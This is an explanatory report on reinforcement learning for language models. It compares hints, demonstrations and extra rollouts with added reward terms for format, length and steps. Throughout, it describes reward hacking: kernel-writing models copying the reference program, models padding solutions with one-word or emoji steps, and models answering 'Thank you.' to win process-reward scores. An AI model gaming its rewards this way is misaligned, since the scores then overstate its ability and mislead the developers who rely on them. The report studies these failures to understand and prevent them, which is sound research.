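# Do hints, demonstrations and extra attempts carry less reward-hacking risk than added reward terms?

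## Why training stalls on hard problems, and the argument for guidance

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring the results of its actions and making well-scored behaviour more likely. Developers use it on language models that have already learned to predict text, mostly to improve them at mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers a computer can check. In the simplest version, the model receives an outcome reward, which is a single score at the end of an attempt, usually 1 for a correct final result and 0 for anything else.

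This works until the problems get hard. The model then almost never answers correctly, so it almost never earns the reward of 1. When a whole set of attempts scores 0, the training procedure can't favor promising attempts over hopeless ones. Developers can add rewards for things the model already manages now and then, such as a required format, a suitable length or a sound intermediate step. Or they can leave the reward unchanged and help the model reach it with hints, demonstrations or more attempts. This report calls such help guidance. It looks safer because each added reward is another thing the model can cheat on. Whether it is safer depends on what happens inside the training procedure and on how "safer" is defined.

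### From a checked answer to a change in the model

A verifier is the program or model that decides whether a final result counts as correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on training its reasoning model of that name, describes two typical verifiers. For mathematics, the model must put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a rule compares it with the known answer. For programming contests, a compiler runs the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to judge reasoning problems because it had seen models hack such judges in large training runs.

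Training alternates between sampling and updating. The model writes several complete attempts at the same problem, and each complete attempt is a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model picks each piece of text partly at random. The verifier scores them all, and the procedure then has to turn the scores into a change in the model. DeepSeek did this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others in its group:

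A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group, r_i and A_i are the reward and advantage of rollout i, and "std" is the standard deviation of the rewards. The update raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for rollouts with a negative one.

In a group of eight rollouts with one correct answer, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. With four correct answers, the advantages would be +1 and −1. A lone success therefore counts for more than one success among many, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among GRPO's biases. Some later versions of GRPO omit the division by the standard deviation. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) omits it because the division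 makes the advantage of a rare correct rollout grow like √((1−p)/p), without limit as the success rate p falls towards zero.

### Eight wrong answers

Now suppose all eight answers are wrong. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Because the update weights each rollout by its advantage, this problem doesn't change the model, even if one attempt failed only at the last line and another never got started.

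When all eight answers are correct, the result is also zero, but the model has little left to learn from that problem. *The Halt Vector* (2026), a work on training models to stop reasoning sooner, calls a problem "dead" if all eight attempts get the same score, and counts the dead problems before starting a training run.

How often will a group contain something to learn from? Let p be the model's unhinted success rate, the chance that one rollout is correct with no hint in the prompt, and let the rollouts be independent. All G rollouts fail with probability (1−p)^G. All G succeed with probability p^G. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance of a mixed group, with right and wrong answers in it, is what remains:

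1 − (1−p)^G − p^G

For groups of eight this gives:

| Unhinted success rate p | All eight wrong | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 0.8% |

The curve peaks at p = 0.5 and falls on both sides. *DRIFT* (2026) gives the useful range for groups of eight as success rates from about 0.18 to 0.82, where at least 80% of groups are mixed. When p is very small, the formula is approximately G times p. With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts yields a mixed group about once in 125 visits, and training runs do not visit a problem that often. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version it trained without demonstrations, and went through its questions about 1.6 times, which makes roughly 26 attempts per question. At a success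 rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one correct answer in 26 attempts is about 2.5%, unless practice on other questions raises the success rate.

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this a "finite-sample pathology" in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*. As long as p is above zero, the expected reward responds to changes in the model. An enormous sample would show which changes increase it, but a sample of eight usually shows nothing. If p is exactly zero, no number of rollouts helps, as *Max Out GRPO Signal* notes.

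The stall is common in practice, though its size varies widely. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and got a correct rollout on fewer than half of them, even with 32 attempts each. Liao and colleagues counted the problems that never produced a correct rollout during a whole GRPO run. The share was 40.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of their three models, and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B on the same training set. Difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the problem, and a set that gives one model too little to learn from may suit another.

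*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that, across training checkpoints, the share of problems with only wrong rollouts correlated at −0.86 with relative performance. This doesn't show that the stall caused the poor performance, since a weaker model will also get more problems entirely wrong. Qu and colleagues offer a mechanism. When they trained on easy and hard problems together, the model kept improving on problems it could already solve, while progress on the hard ones soon levelled off. They also rewarded randomness in word choice to make the samples more varied, but the text became wildly random and the model solved hardly any more of the hard problems.

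One popular measure is to skip groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. DAPO, a successor to GRPO, does this, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Skipping these groups saves effort, but it also drops the hardest problems from training, and the model has the most to learn from those.

### Added rewards and added help

A dense shaping term is an added reward for something other than the final result, where "dense" refers to how often the model can earn it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags, with the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. DAPO uses a length term that subtracts more reward the further a response runs past a set limit. Step rewards give credit for parts of the solution. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a language model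 judge gives partial credit for each of five key components of the known solution that appears in the attempt.

Any of these reward terms can end the stall in the narrow sense of producing an update. If all eight answers are wrong but three have the tags in place, the rewards and advantages differ, and the update moves the model towards using tags. Developers usually add a format term to make answers readable or easy to extract, not to teach mathematics. A step reward is a more serious attempt to guide the model towards the solution, but its success depends on the judge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a judge which rewards plausible-looking steps may teach a model to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

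Guidance instead raises p, the model's success rate. A hint is text that the developer adds to the problem during training and leaves out once the model is in use. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a weak hint with a strong one for a problem where the model fails to simplify an expression. The weak hint is "try factoring the left-hand side". The strong one gives the factored form, x² − 5x + 6 = (x−2)(x−3), which is the critical step. Hints can also be longer. Qu and colleagues put the opening part of a correct solution in the prompt and have the model continue from it. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.3, the chance that a group of eight attempts is mixed rises from 0.8% to 94%. A hint that raises the rate to 0.99 is too strong, because nearly every group is then entirely right and the chance of a mixed one is only 7.7%.

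A demonstration is a full or partial solution, written by a person or another model, that the model is trained on. LUFFY, a method that Liao and colleagues tested against their own, replaces one of the model's rollouts with a correct solution by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, so the group has at least one success. Hints and demonstrations of this sort usually draw on privileged information, such as a reference solution, that is available during training but not when the model is used.

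Rollout scaling needs none of this, because the developer just samples more attempts per problem and waits for a rare success. Going from 8 rollouts to 64 takes eight times as much sampling. It raises the chance of a mixed group from 7.7% to about 47% when the success rate is 0.01, but only from 0.8% to about 6% when the success rate is 0.001.

### Reward hacking and three failures that resemble it

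Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that misses what the reward was meant to measure. In their survey of the field, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retell the classic case of a boat-racing agent. Its designers rewarded it for collecting items along the course as well as for winning. The agent circled in a small area, collected the same items over and over, and never finished the race.

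Language models do similar things. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, to replace a given reference program. Smaller models often copied the reference program or called it from their own code, and so earned reward without writing the kernel.

Training can also go wrong when every answer that received a reward of 1 was correct and involved no reward hacking. Three such failures matter for guidance.

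A model trained on demonstrations copies their habits as well as their mathematics, including needless detours, mistakes and blind spots. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for training DeepSeek-R1-Zero without demonstrations. It argued that human reasoning traces introduce human cognitive biases and keep the model from finding better routes that no person would take.

Training-use mismatch is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. The model may be trained on prompts with hints and then used on prompts without them, or it may be trained on text that it would almost never write itself. The mismatch is not necessarily harmful, just as a pupil who practises with a worked example may still manage an exam without one.

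Dependence on help is the case where the pupil does not manage. The model succeeds with the hint and fails without it, because it has learned to use hints and not to solve problems. Xia and colleagues measure the tendency as hint reliance:

ρ = log π(τ | q + h) − log π(τ | q)

Here τ is a correct solution, q the problem, h the hint, and π the probability the model assigns to the solution. If a correct solution is a hundred times more probable with the hint than without it, the reliance is log 100, or about 4.6. A value near zero means the model would have been about as likely to write the solution without the hint.

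A developer may find it hard to tell these failures from reward hacking, since in both cases the training scores overstate the model's ability. But the causes differ and need different fixes. A stricter verifier can stop a model from copying the reference program, but it can't stop a model from needing a hint to solve problems correctly.

### The argument in four premises

The case for guidance can now take the form of an argument:

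1. An added reward term gives the model something to gain besides the intended result.
2. Guidance leaves the reward function unchanged.
3. So guidance adds nothing new to exploit.
4. What the model learns with guidance survives the removal of the guidance.

The argument that guidance carries less risk than added reward terms is a reconstruction from premises in different sources. Yang and colleagues state the first almost outright, that each additional shaping component gives the model something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) explains why hard problems make matters worse. When correct answers are almost out of reach, a bonus (in that work, for varied solutions) is much easier to earn, and the model may pursue it and neglect the answer. The first premise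 is a generalisation with at least one possible exception in potential-based shaping, a mathematical construction that leaves the best policy unchanged.

Liao and colleagues, who call their method SAGE, argue for the second premise most plainly, stressing that the task reward stays the same and that hints change only which rollouts the model produces. They are concerned with the vanished update, not cheating, so the step to premise 3 goes further than they do. That step also assumes that a model can exploit only what the reward function contains. Both repairs keep the outcome reward, so any flaw in the verifier remains under both. Premise 3 is only that guidance adds no new flaws.

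Premise 4 is about the model after training, when SAGE drops its hints. Qu and colleagues say that what their model learned from partial solutions carried over to the same problems without those solutions. They attribute this to the model's ability to follow an instruction to build on a partial solution, and to backtrack and rethink it while reasoning. As a result, they say, guided attempts pass through some of the same situations as unguided ones.

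Which premises the argument needs depends on what counts as risk. If the risk is reward hacking in the strict sense, premises 1 to 3 are enough, and a model that fails without its hints is disappointing but not a counterexample. If the risk is that good training scores hide a model that does something other than what its developers wanted, then copied habits, mismatch and dependence all count, and the argument also needs premise 4. The title question uses the strict term, but a developer choosing between guidance and added reward terms will probably have the wider risk in mind. It is quite possible that guidance carries less risk than added reward terms in the strict sense but more in the wider one.

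## What an added reward term does to the objective

Premise 1 is that an added reward term gives the model something to gain besides the intended result. In the standard illustration, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on part of every circle and lost none on the rest.

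Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a task in which each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose we add 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one move back then total (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, and the agent can repeat the pair forever. Reaching the goal would end these rewards, so the best policy (rule for choosing actions) is never to reach it. Subtracting 3 for each move back fixes this. The pair then totals (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as with no added rewards.

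### Rewards built from differences

This remedy works in general, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When an action a takes the agent from s to s′, add

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding F doesn't change which policies are best, whatever potential the developer chooses.

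In the proof, Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Adding F turns Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, all the actions available in a state lose the same amount and keep their order. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy, so nearly best policies also stay nearly best.

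*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other added term, unless it only rescales the whole reward, will make a worse policy score best in some environment. Without further knowledge of the environment, the developer therefore has no guarantee that such a term is safe, though it may do no harm in a particular task. Most familiar bonuses lack this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which actions score highest, and that a bonus given at every step can favour dragging the task out.

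### A solution in three steps

Yang and colleagues describe the usual setup for language models, in which the state is the problem plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). Nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1, so F equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Take a solution that goes from the problem s₀ through two partial solutions, s₁ and s₂, to a finished answer s₃. The added rewards sum to

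[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes, which means that everything in the middle cancels. If finished answers have a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Suppose a judge supplies the potentials and overrates a wrong solution:

| | Φ(s₀) | Φ(s₁) | Φ(s₂) | Φ(s₃) | Added reward per step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.3, −0.1, −0.4 | −0.2 |
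| Wrong but plausible solution | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.7, −0.2, −0.7 | −0.2 |

The wrong solution receives more of the added reward at first but loses that lead by the end. With the outcome reward included, the correct solution totals 0.8 and the wrong one −0.2, so the gap is still exactly 1.

The potential must be zero at the end. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. If the wrong answer kept a potential of 0.7 for its neat layout, its added rewards would sum to +0.5, and the term would be an ordinary bonus for layout. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which is about controlling the software around a language model, proves that in finite episodes the added term shifts the expected total reward by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. Its experiments, however, set the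 potential to zero everywhere and reward only the finished task.

### Why GRPO cancels a safe term

All rollouts of a problem start from the same text, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for all of them, and GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this by showing that a constant shifts every reward and the mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Eight wrong answers now score −0.2 each instead of 0, but every advantage is still 0, so the safe term does not end the stall.

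*Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that ordinary bonuses likewise stop affecting training once every rollout earns them. A format bonus, for example, affects training only while some rollouts in a group lack the format.

A potential-based term can still help if the training procedure assigns credit step by step. Plain GRPO does not. With an outcome reward and γ = 1, it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves, so a solution that succeeds through one good step has its filler reinforced just as much. Other procedures weight each step by the rewards that come from that step onwards. From state s_t to the end, the shaping term sums to −Φ(s_t), so the step taken there gets the weight

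R − Φ(s_t)

where R is the outcome reward. Subtracting an expected score from the actual one is what reinforcement learning calls a baseline. In the wrong solution above, the three steps get weights of −0.2, −0.9 and −0.7. Most of the blame falls on what the model did after it had reached a promising position.

A baseline doesn't bias the average update. It subtracts the same amount from the weight of every possible continuation, and the model can't make all of them less probable at once. If the potential is a good estimate of the chance of success, the updates become less noisy and the model needs fewer samples. But eight wrong answers with potentials between 0 and 1 still produce no positive weights, because R is 0 for all of them.

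Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that keep an estimate of Q for each state and action, adding the shaping term leads to the same updates as using the potentials as initial estimates. The term gives these algorithms a head start. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so it can't get a head start this way.

### Eight wrong answers and a small bonus

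An ordinary format bonus behaves very differently. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but four earn 0.1 for having the required tags. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.05, so the four tagged answers get an advantage of (0.1 − 0.05)/0.05 = +1 and the other four get −1.

| Group of eight | Advantages with division by the standard deviation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Four right, four wrong | ±1 | ±0.5 |
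| All wrong, four with a bonus of 0.1 | ±1 | ±0.05 |
| All wrong, four with a bonus of 0.001 | ±1 | ±0.0005 |

The update towards tags is therefore as strong as an update towards correct answers would be. The developer can't weaken it by making the bonus smaller, because the size of the bonus cancels. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this cancellation for groups whose main scores are all the same, and notes that it generally fails in mixed groups. If one of the eight answers is correct but untagged, and four of the wrong ones are tagged, the correct answer gets +2.62, the tagged wrong answers −0.24 and the untagged wrong answers −0.56, so the bonus still affects the update, but much less than correctness does.

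The bonus has the most effect on problems the model can't solve, which are the problems developers want extra reward terms for.

Removing the division restores the true proportions. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this change improved both the quality and the variety of the outputs when the reward was learned and therefore noisy. The incentive remains, though, because the tagged answers still have the higher reward and nothing else in the group offsets it.

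Large bonuses also cause problems in mixed groups. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct rollout can get a negative advantage when the reward adds other terms to correctness. For example, DeepSeek weighted tags and correctness equally for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If each earns 1, a group's four correct, tagged rollouts get 2 each, while its three wrong, tagged rollouts and one correct, untagged rollout get 1 each. The correct, untagged rollout then has an advantage of −1, the same as the wrong ones.

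### A term that only looks safe

Wang (2026) encountered the cancellation in the main experiments of *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, which trained agents on household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. At each step, the model predicted what it would observe next, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The added reward was 0.1 times the change in this score from one step to the next, and the reward for finishing the task was 10. Because the intermediate scores cancel when these changes are summed, the added rewards could change an episode's total by at most 0.1.

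Even so, training collapsed in all eleven runs that kept both this term and the usual division by the standard deviation. In ALFWorld, the agents drifted into situations where nothing unexpected happened, and ended up with perfect predictions and a success rate of about zero. Cutting the term's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help. When Wang removed only the division, the success rate was 51.6%, against 49.5% for ordinary GRPO. A run without either reached 52.6%, so the term had no measurable benefit even when it did no harm.

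The 1999 theorem does not cover this result, because its potential depends only on the state, whereas Wang's agents could raise their score by making easier predictions. Wang's implementation of GRPO also compared the rewards of single steps with one another, so the calculation never used the telescoped sum. Wang worked alone, trained with a quarter of the usual budget and ran most settings only once. The small differences in success rate may well be noise, but a collapse at three model sizes and three weights is hard to attribute to chance.

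The standard guarantee is harder to apply when the potential changes during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a potential based on a prediction of how much text the model has left to generate. Because that prediction depends on the current model, the guarantee no longer applies directly if the developer updates the model and the prediction together. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites an older result that a potential may change over time without losing the guarantee. The two claims are compatible if each state has the same potential when the agent enters it and when it leaves, since the sum then still telescopes. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which rewards steps in formal proofs, imitates the potential-based form but doesn't claim its guarantee.

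### Correcting the rewards for steps

Step rewards in language-model training usually come from a process reward model, which scores each line of a solution. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues propose two ways to combine these scores with a sparse outcome reward in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, an extended abstract at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents.

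Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts the average step reward of the episode from each step reward:

F′_t = F_t − F̄

where F_t is the reward for step t and F̄ the average over the episode. The corrected rewards sum to zero, so a long, plausible and wrong solution can't build up a high total. But for the same reason, GRM disappears from plain GRPO. If the developer adds up the rewards of each rollout before comparing them, only the outcome reward remains.

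Protecting the total reward isn't enough if the developer applies the corrected rewards step by step. Suppose two solutions share the same first two lines, which score +1 and −1. One ends with a line that scores +1 and gives a wrong answer, and the other ends with a line that scores −1 and gives the right answer. The average scores are +1/3 and −1/3. Subtracting them leaves the wrong last line with a reward of 0.67 and the right one with −0.67 plus the outcome reward of 1, or 0.33. The totals are still 0 and 1, but a procedure that weights each step only by the rewards from that step onwards would prefer the wrong line, because it ignores the offsetting corrections to the earlier lines. *CASI* (2026), a method for search agents, centres step credits in a similar way and also limits their size. This preserves a rollout's average advantage, but the advantage of single actions still rises or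 falls.

The other method is Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), which the group had introduced for reinforcement learning in general in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). It uses a reference level U*, the most step reward the model obtained from a given point. ADOPS cuts a wrong rollout's step rewards until they total less than 1 + U*, and tops up a correct rollout's until they total at least U*. The outcome reward adds 1 to the correct rollout, so every correct rollout scores higher than every wrong one. Wrong rollouts can still have different totals below 1 + U*, so ADOPS can produce an update from eight wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation would magnify those differences, as it does a format bonus.

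Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 exam questions, with every line labelled +1 or −1. With uncorrected step rewards, 3.2% of all solutions were wrong but had the highest total reward for their question, and 44.8% were correct but did not. The larger figure overstates the problem because it includes correct solutions that scored below only other correct solutions. Both figures fell to zero under either method. For GRM this was guaranteed, because the step rewards drop out of the total. The test confirms the algebra, but Forbes and colleagues report no training run, so they don't show whether a model learns anything more from the corrected rewards than from the outcome reward alone.

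### Paying bonuses only for correct answers

A simpler protection makes the bonus conditional on success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training, recommends

R = R_goal + g(R_goal) · (R_aux1 + R_aux2 + …)

where R_goal is the reward for the result, the R_aux terms are the bonuses, and the gate g is close to zero for wrong answers. For a search agent, this stopped rewards for low cost and well-sourced answers from paying out when the answer was wrong. *ExTra* (2026) does something similar with a bonus for unusual solutions. It pays the bonus only on correct answers and adds it after normalization, so the bonus can't place a wrong answer above a correct one in the same group.

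Giving a bonus only for correct answers keeps every correct rollout ranked above every incorrect one, but training can still lower the success rate. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1. One style of reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and earns no bonus, while a shorter style succeeds 80% of the time and earns a bonus of 0.2 for each correct answer. The expected rewards are 0.90 and 0.96, so training favours the less reliable style. A small enough bonus would avoid this.

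*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for reasoning quality only when the solution is correct, and reports gains of up to 3.9%. The paper claims the 1999 guarantee by treating the bonus as a difference of potentials. But the bonus is also meant to separate efficient correct solutions from rambling ones, and a potential-based term with zero potential at the end can't do that in the total reward. The correctness gate probably protects against reward hacking more than the theorem does.

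Gated bonuses don't help with the original problem, because if all eight answers are wrong, none gets a bonus and the model learns nothing.

### Which added terms premise 1 covers

| Added term | Can it change which policy is best? | Can it produce an update from eight wrong answers in plain GRPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based, with zero potential at the end | No | No |
| GRM, summed over the rollout | No | No |
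| Bonus only for correct answers | Yes | No |
| ADOPS | No, by its developers' proof | Yes |
| Ordinary bonus for format, length or steps | Yes | Yes |

Premise 1 is true of only some added reward terms. It holds fully for ordinary bonuses for format, length and steps. It holds only partly for gated bonuses, which give the model nothing for a wrong answer but can change which correct responses it prefers. It is false for potential-based terms, and for GRM when the developer sums the rewards over the whole rollout.

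However, these exceptions don't help much with the stall. To end it in plain GRPO, a term must score some wrong answers above others, which lets the model earn more reward without solving the problem. This is true even of ADOPS, because its guarantee concerns the best policy, and a model that almost never succeeds is far from that policy. So in plain GRPO, premise 1 holds for every added term that can end the stall.

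## What happened when models were rewarded for format, length and steps

The algebra shows what a model could gain from an added reward, but not whether a real model finds the exploit within a few hundred updates or how much accuracy it loses as a result. The best evidence is on step rewards, where models found exploits quickly and one lost more than half its accuracy. There is less evidence on length, and even less on format. Some added terms have helped, so it is useful to compare their designs with those that failed.

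### Steps that add only reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained the small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the procedure from which GRPO descends, which can give each step its own credit. The reward for a solution of K steps was

5C + r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K

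where C is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r_k is the score, at most 1, that a process reward model gave step k.

Six steps that scored 0.9 each were therefore worth more than the right answer, and the model soon wrote far more than six. On a problem that asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9, and then wrote steps that were just a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but each one still added to the total, which reached 146.

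The way the process reward model was trained helps explain this. Gao and colleagues labelled a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from that point reached the right answer. A needless step after a sound one will usually pass that test, because a continuation can still reach the right answer from there.

| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH test set |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
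| Outcome reward only | 30.6% |
| Outcome reward and step scores | 11.2% |
| The same, with Clip | 30.3% |
| The same, with Delta | 30.7% |
| The same, with Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The second and third rows differ only in the step scores, so comparing them is a rare controlled test of a single added reward term. The model got much worse as training went on, so the 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the data.

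Clip and Delta are two ways of limiting the total reward. Clip replaces each score with min(r_k − η, 0), where η is a threshold, so steps that score below η get a negative reward and all others get zero. Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next, r_k − r_{k+1}, except that the second-last step keeps its score and the last gets zero. If three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 before a final answer, the rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. They sum to 0.9, the score of the first step, and adding fifty more steps between the first step and the final answer would not change that sum.

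Delta resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee. Its total depends on the score of the first step, which the model writes, so the model can still earn reward for something other than a correct answer. That extra reward is at most 1, compared with 5 for a correct answer.

Simpler methods did worse. Gao and colleagues found that a fixed penalty per step and an average over length could both still score padding above the reference solution when tested on artificially padded solutions. Clip and Delta together beat the outcome reward on nearly every measure across six models, but the gains were often tiny. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, rose from 83.30% to 83.38% after training.

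### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Human labels did not solve the problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had judged every step of many solutions. When they added up its scores in the usual way, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. An outcome reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

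This time the model learned to think about problems without solving them. Cheng and colleagues blame the sum. They show a wrong solution from training that has three steps of planning followed by six of calculation:

| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by weakest step (smoothed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
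| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

A step's summed credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Here the process reward model correctly gave the errors negative scores. But planning is easy to do without error, so the planning steps accumulated positive credit, while even the sound fourth step received negative credit because of the scores that followed it. The update therefore made planning more likely and calculating less likely.

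The alternative, which Cheng and colleagues call PURE, values a solution by its worst step. If step w has the lowest score, the credit for step t is

G_t = r_w if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps up to the worst one share its score, because they led to it, and later steps get nothing. To implement this, Cheng and colleagues weight the scores and then add them up as before:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

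Low scores get the largest weights, and as T approaches zero the sum approaches the strict rule. The last column of the table uses T = 1, while the training runs used T = 0.1. Every step of the wrong solution now loses credit, and the first error loses the most.

Using the minimum step score removes the reason to pad a solution, because another good step can't raise the lowest score, though it would always increase the sum. The minimum also keeps the credit within the range of a single score, however long the solution becomes.

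With this change, training on step scores alone worked for a while. The best checkpoint (saved version of the model) averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks, versus 48.3% for training on the outcome reward alone. The runs with step scores needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, one of the five. This substantial benefit is one reason developers keep returning to step rewards despite their poor record.

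### One giant step, or none

Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step has its own weakness, because adding a step can lower the score but never raise it, so the safest solution has very few steps. The other two exploits in *Stop Summation* involve too few steps, although Cheng and colleagues explain them differently.

They trace the first to the choice of baseline. One version subtracted the average score per step of the other solutions in the group, once for every step. Suppose that average is 0.2, and three solutions each have a total of 0.6:

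| Steps in the solution | Total score | Subtracted | Advantage at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

Among solutions with equally good scores, the one with the fewest steps wins. The model ended up writing each solution as one enormous step, which leaves a process reward model with only one step to score. The exploit came from the advantage calculation, not the scores. Cheng and colleagues fixed it with a baseline that counts tokens and divides by the maximum length, which is the same for every solution.

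In the last exploit, the model stopped attempting the problem. It wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and received high scores. The process reward model reads from left to right and judges each step without access to any later text. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, and the process reward model could not detect that it was the whole solution.

This happened in every experiment that used step scores alone. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it began at training step 270, when the step rewards rose and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The 49.3% comes from a checkpoint saved before the drop, so it measures what a developer can get by stopping in time. To know when to stop, the developer needs correct answers to check against, even if the training doesn't use them.

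Using a few of those answers in training was enough to prevent the exploit. Cheng and colleagues gave an outcome reward on about 800 of their 8,000 problems and step scores on all of them:

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Step scores | Step scores, with outcome reward on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
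| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Most of the mixed reward's lead in the 53.3% result comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the outcome reward scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed reward averaged 46.0% and the outcome reward 45.3%. The gains for the other two models are more convincing, because the mixed reward leads by more than three points even without AMC23.

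### A collapse within five updates

The mixture can also fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training went normally for 360 steps. At step 361, long and highly repetitive responses began to appear among those the verifier accepted as correct. Training collapsed at step 365, with sharp drops in both accuracy and reward.

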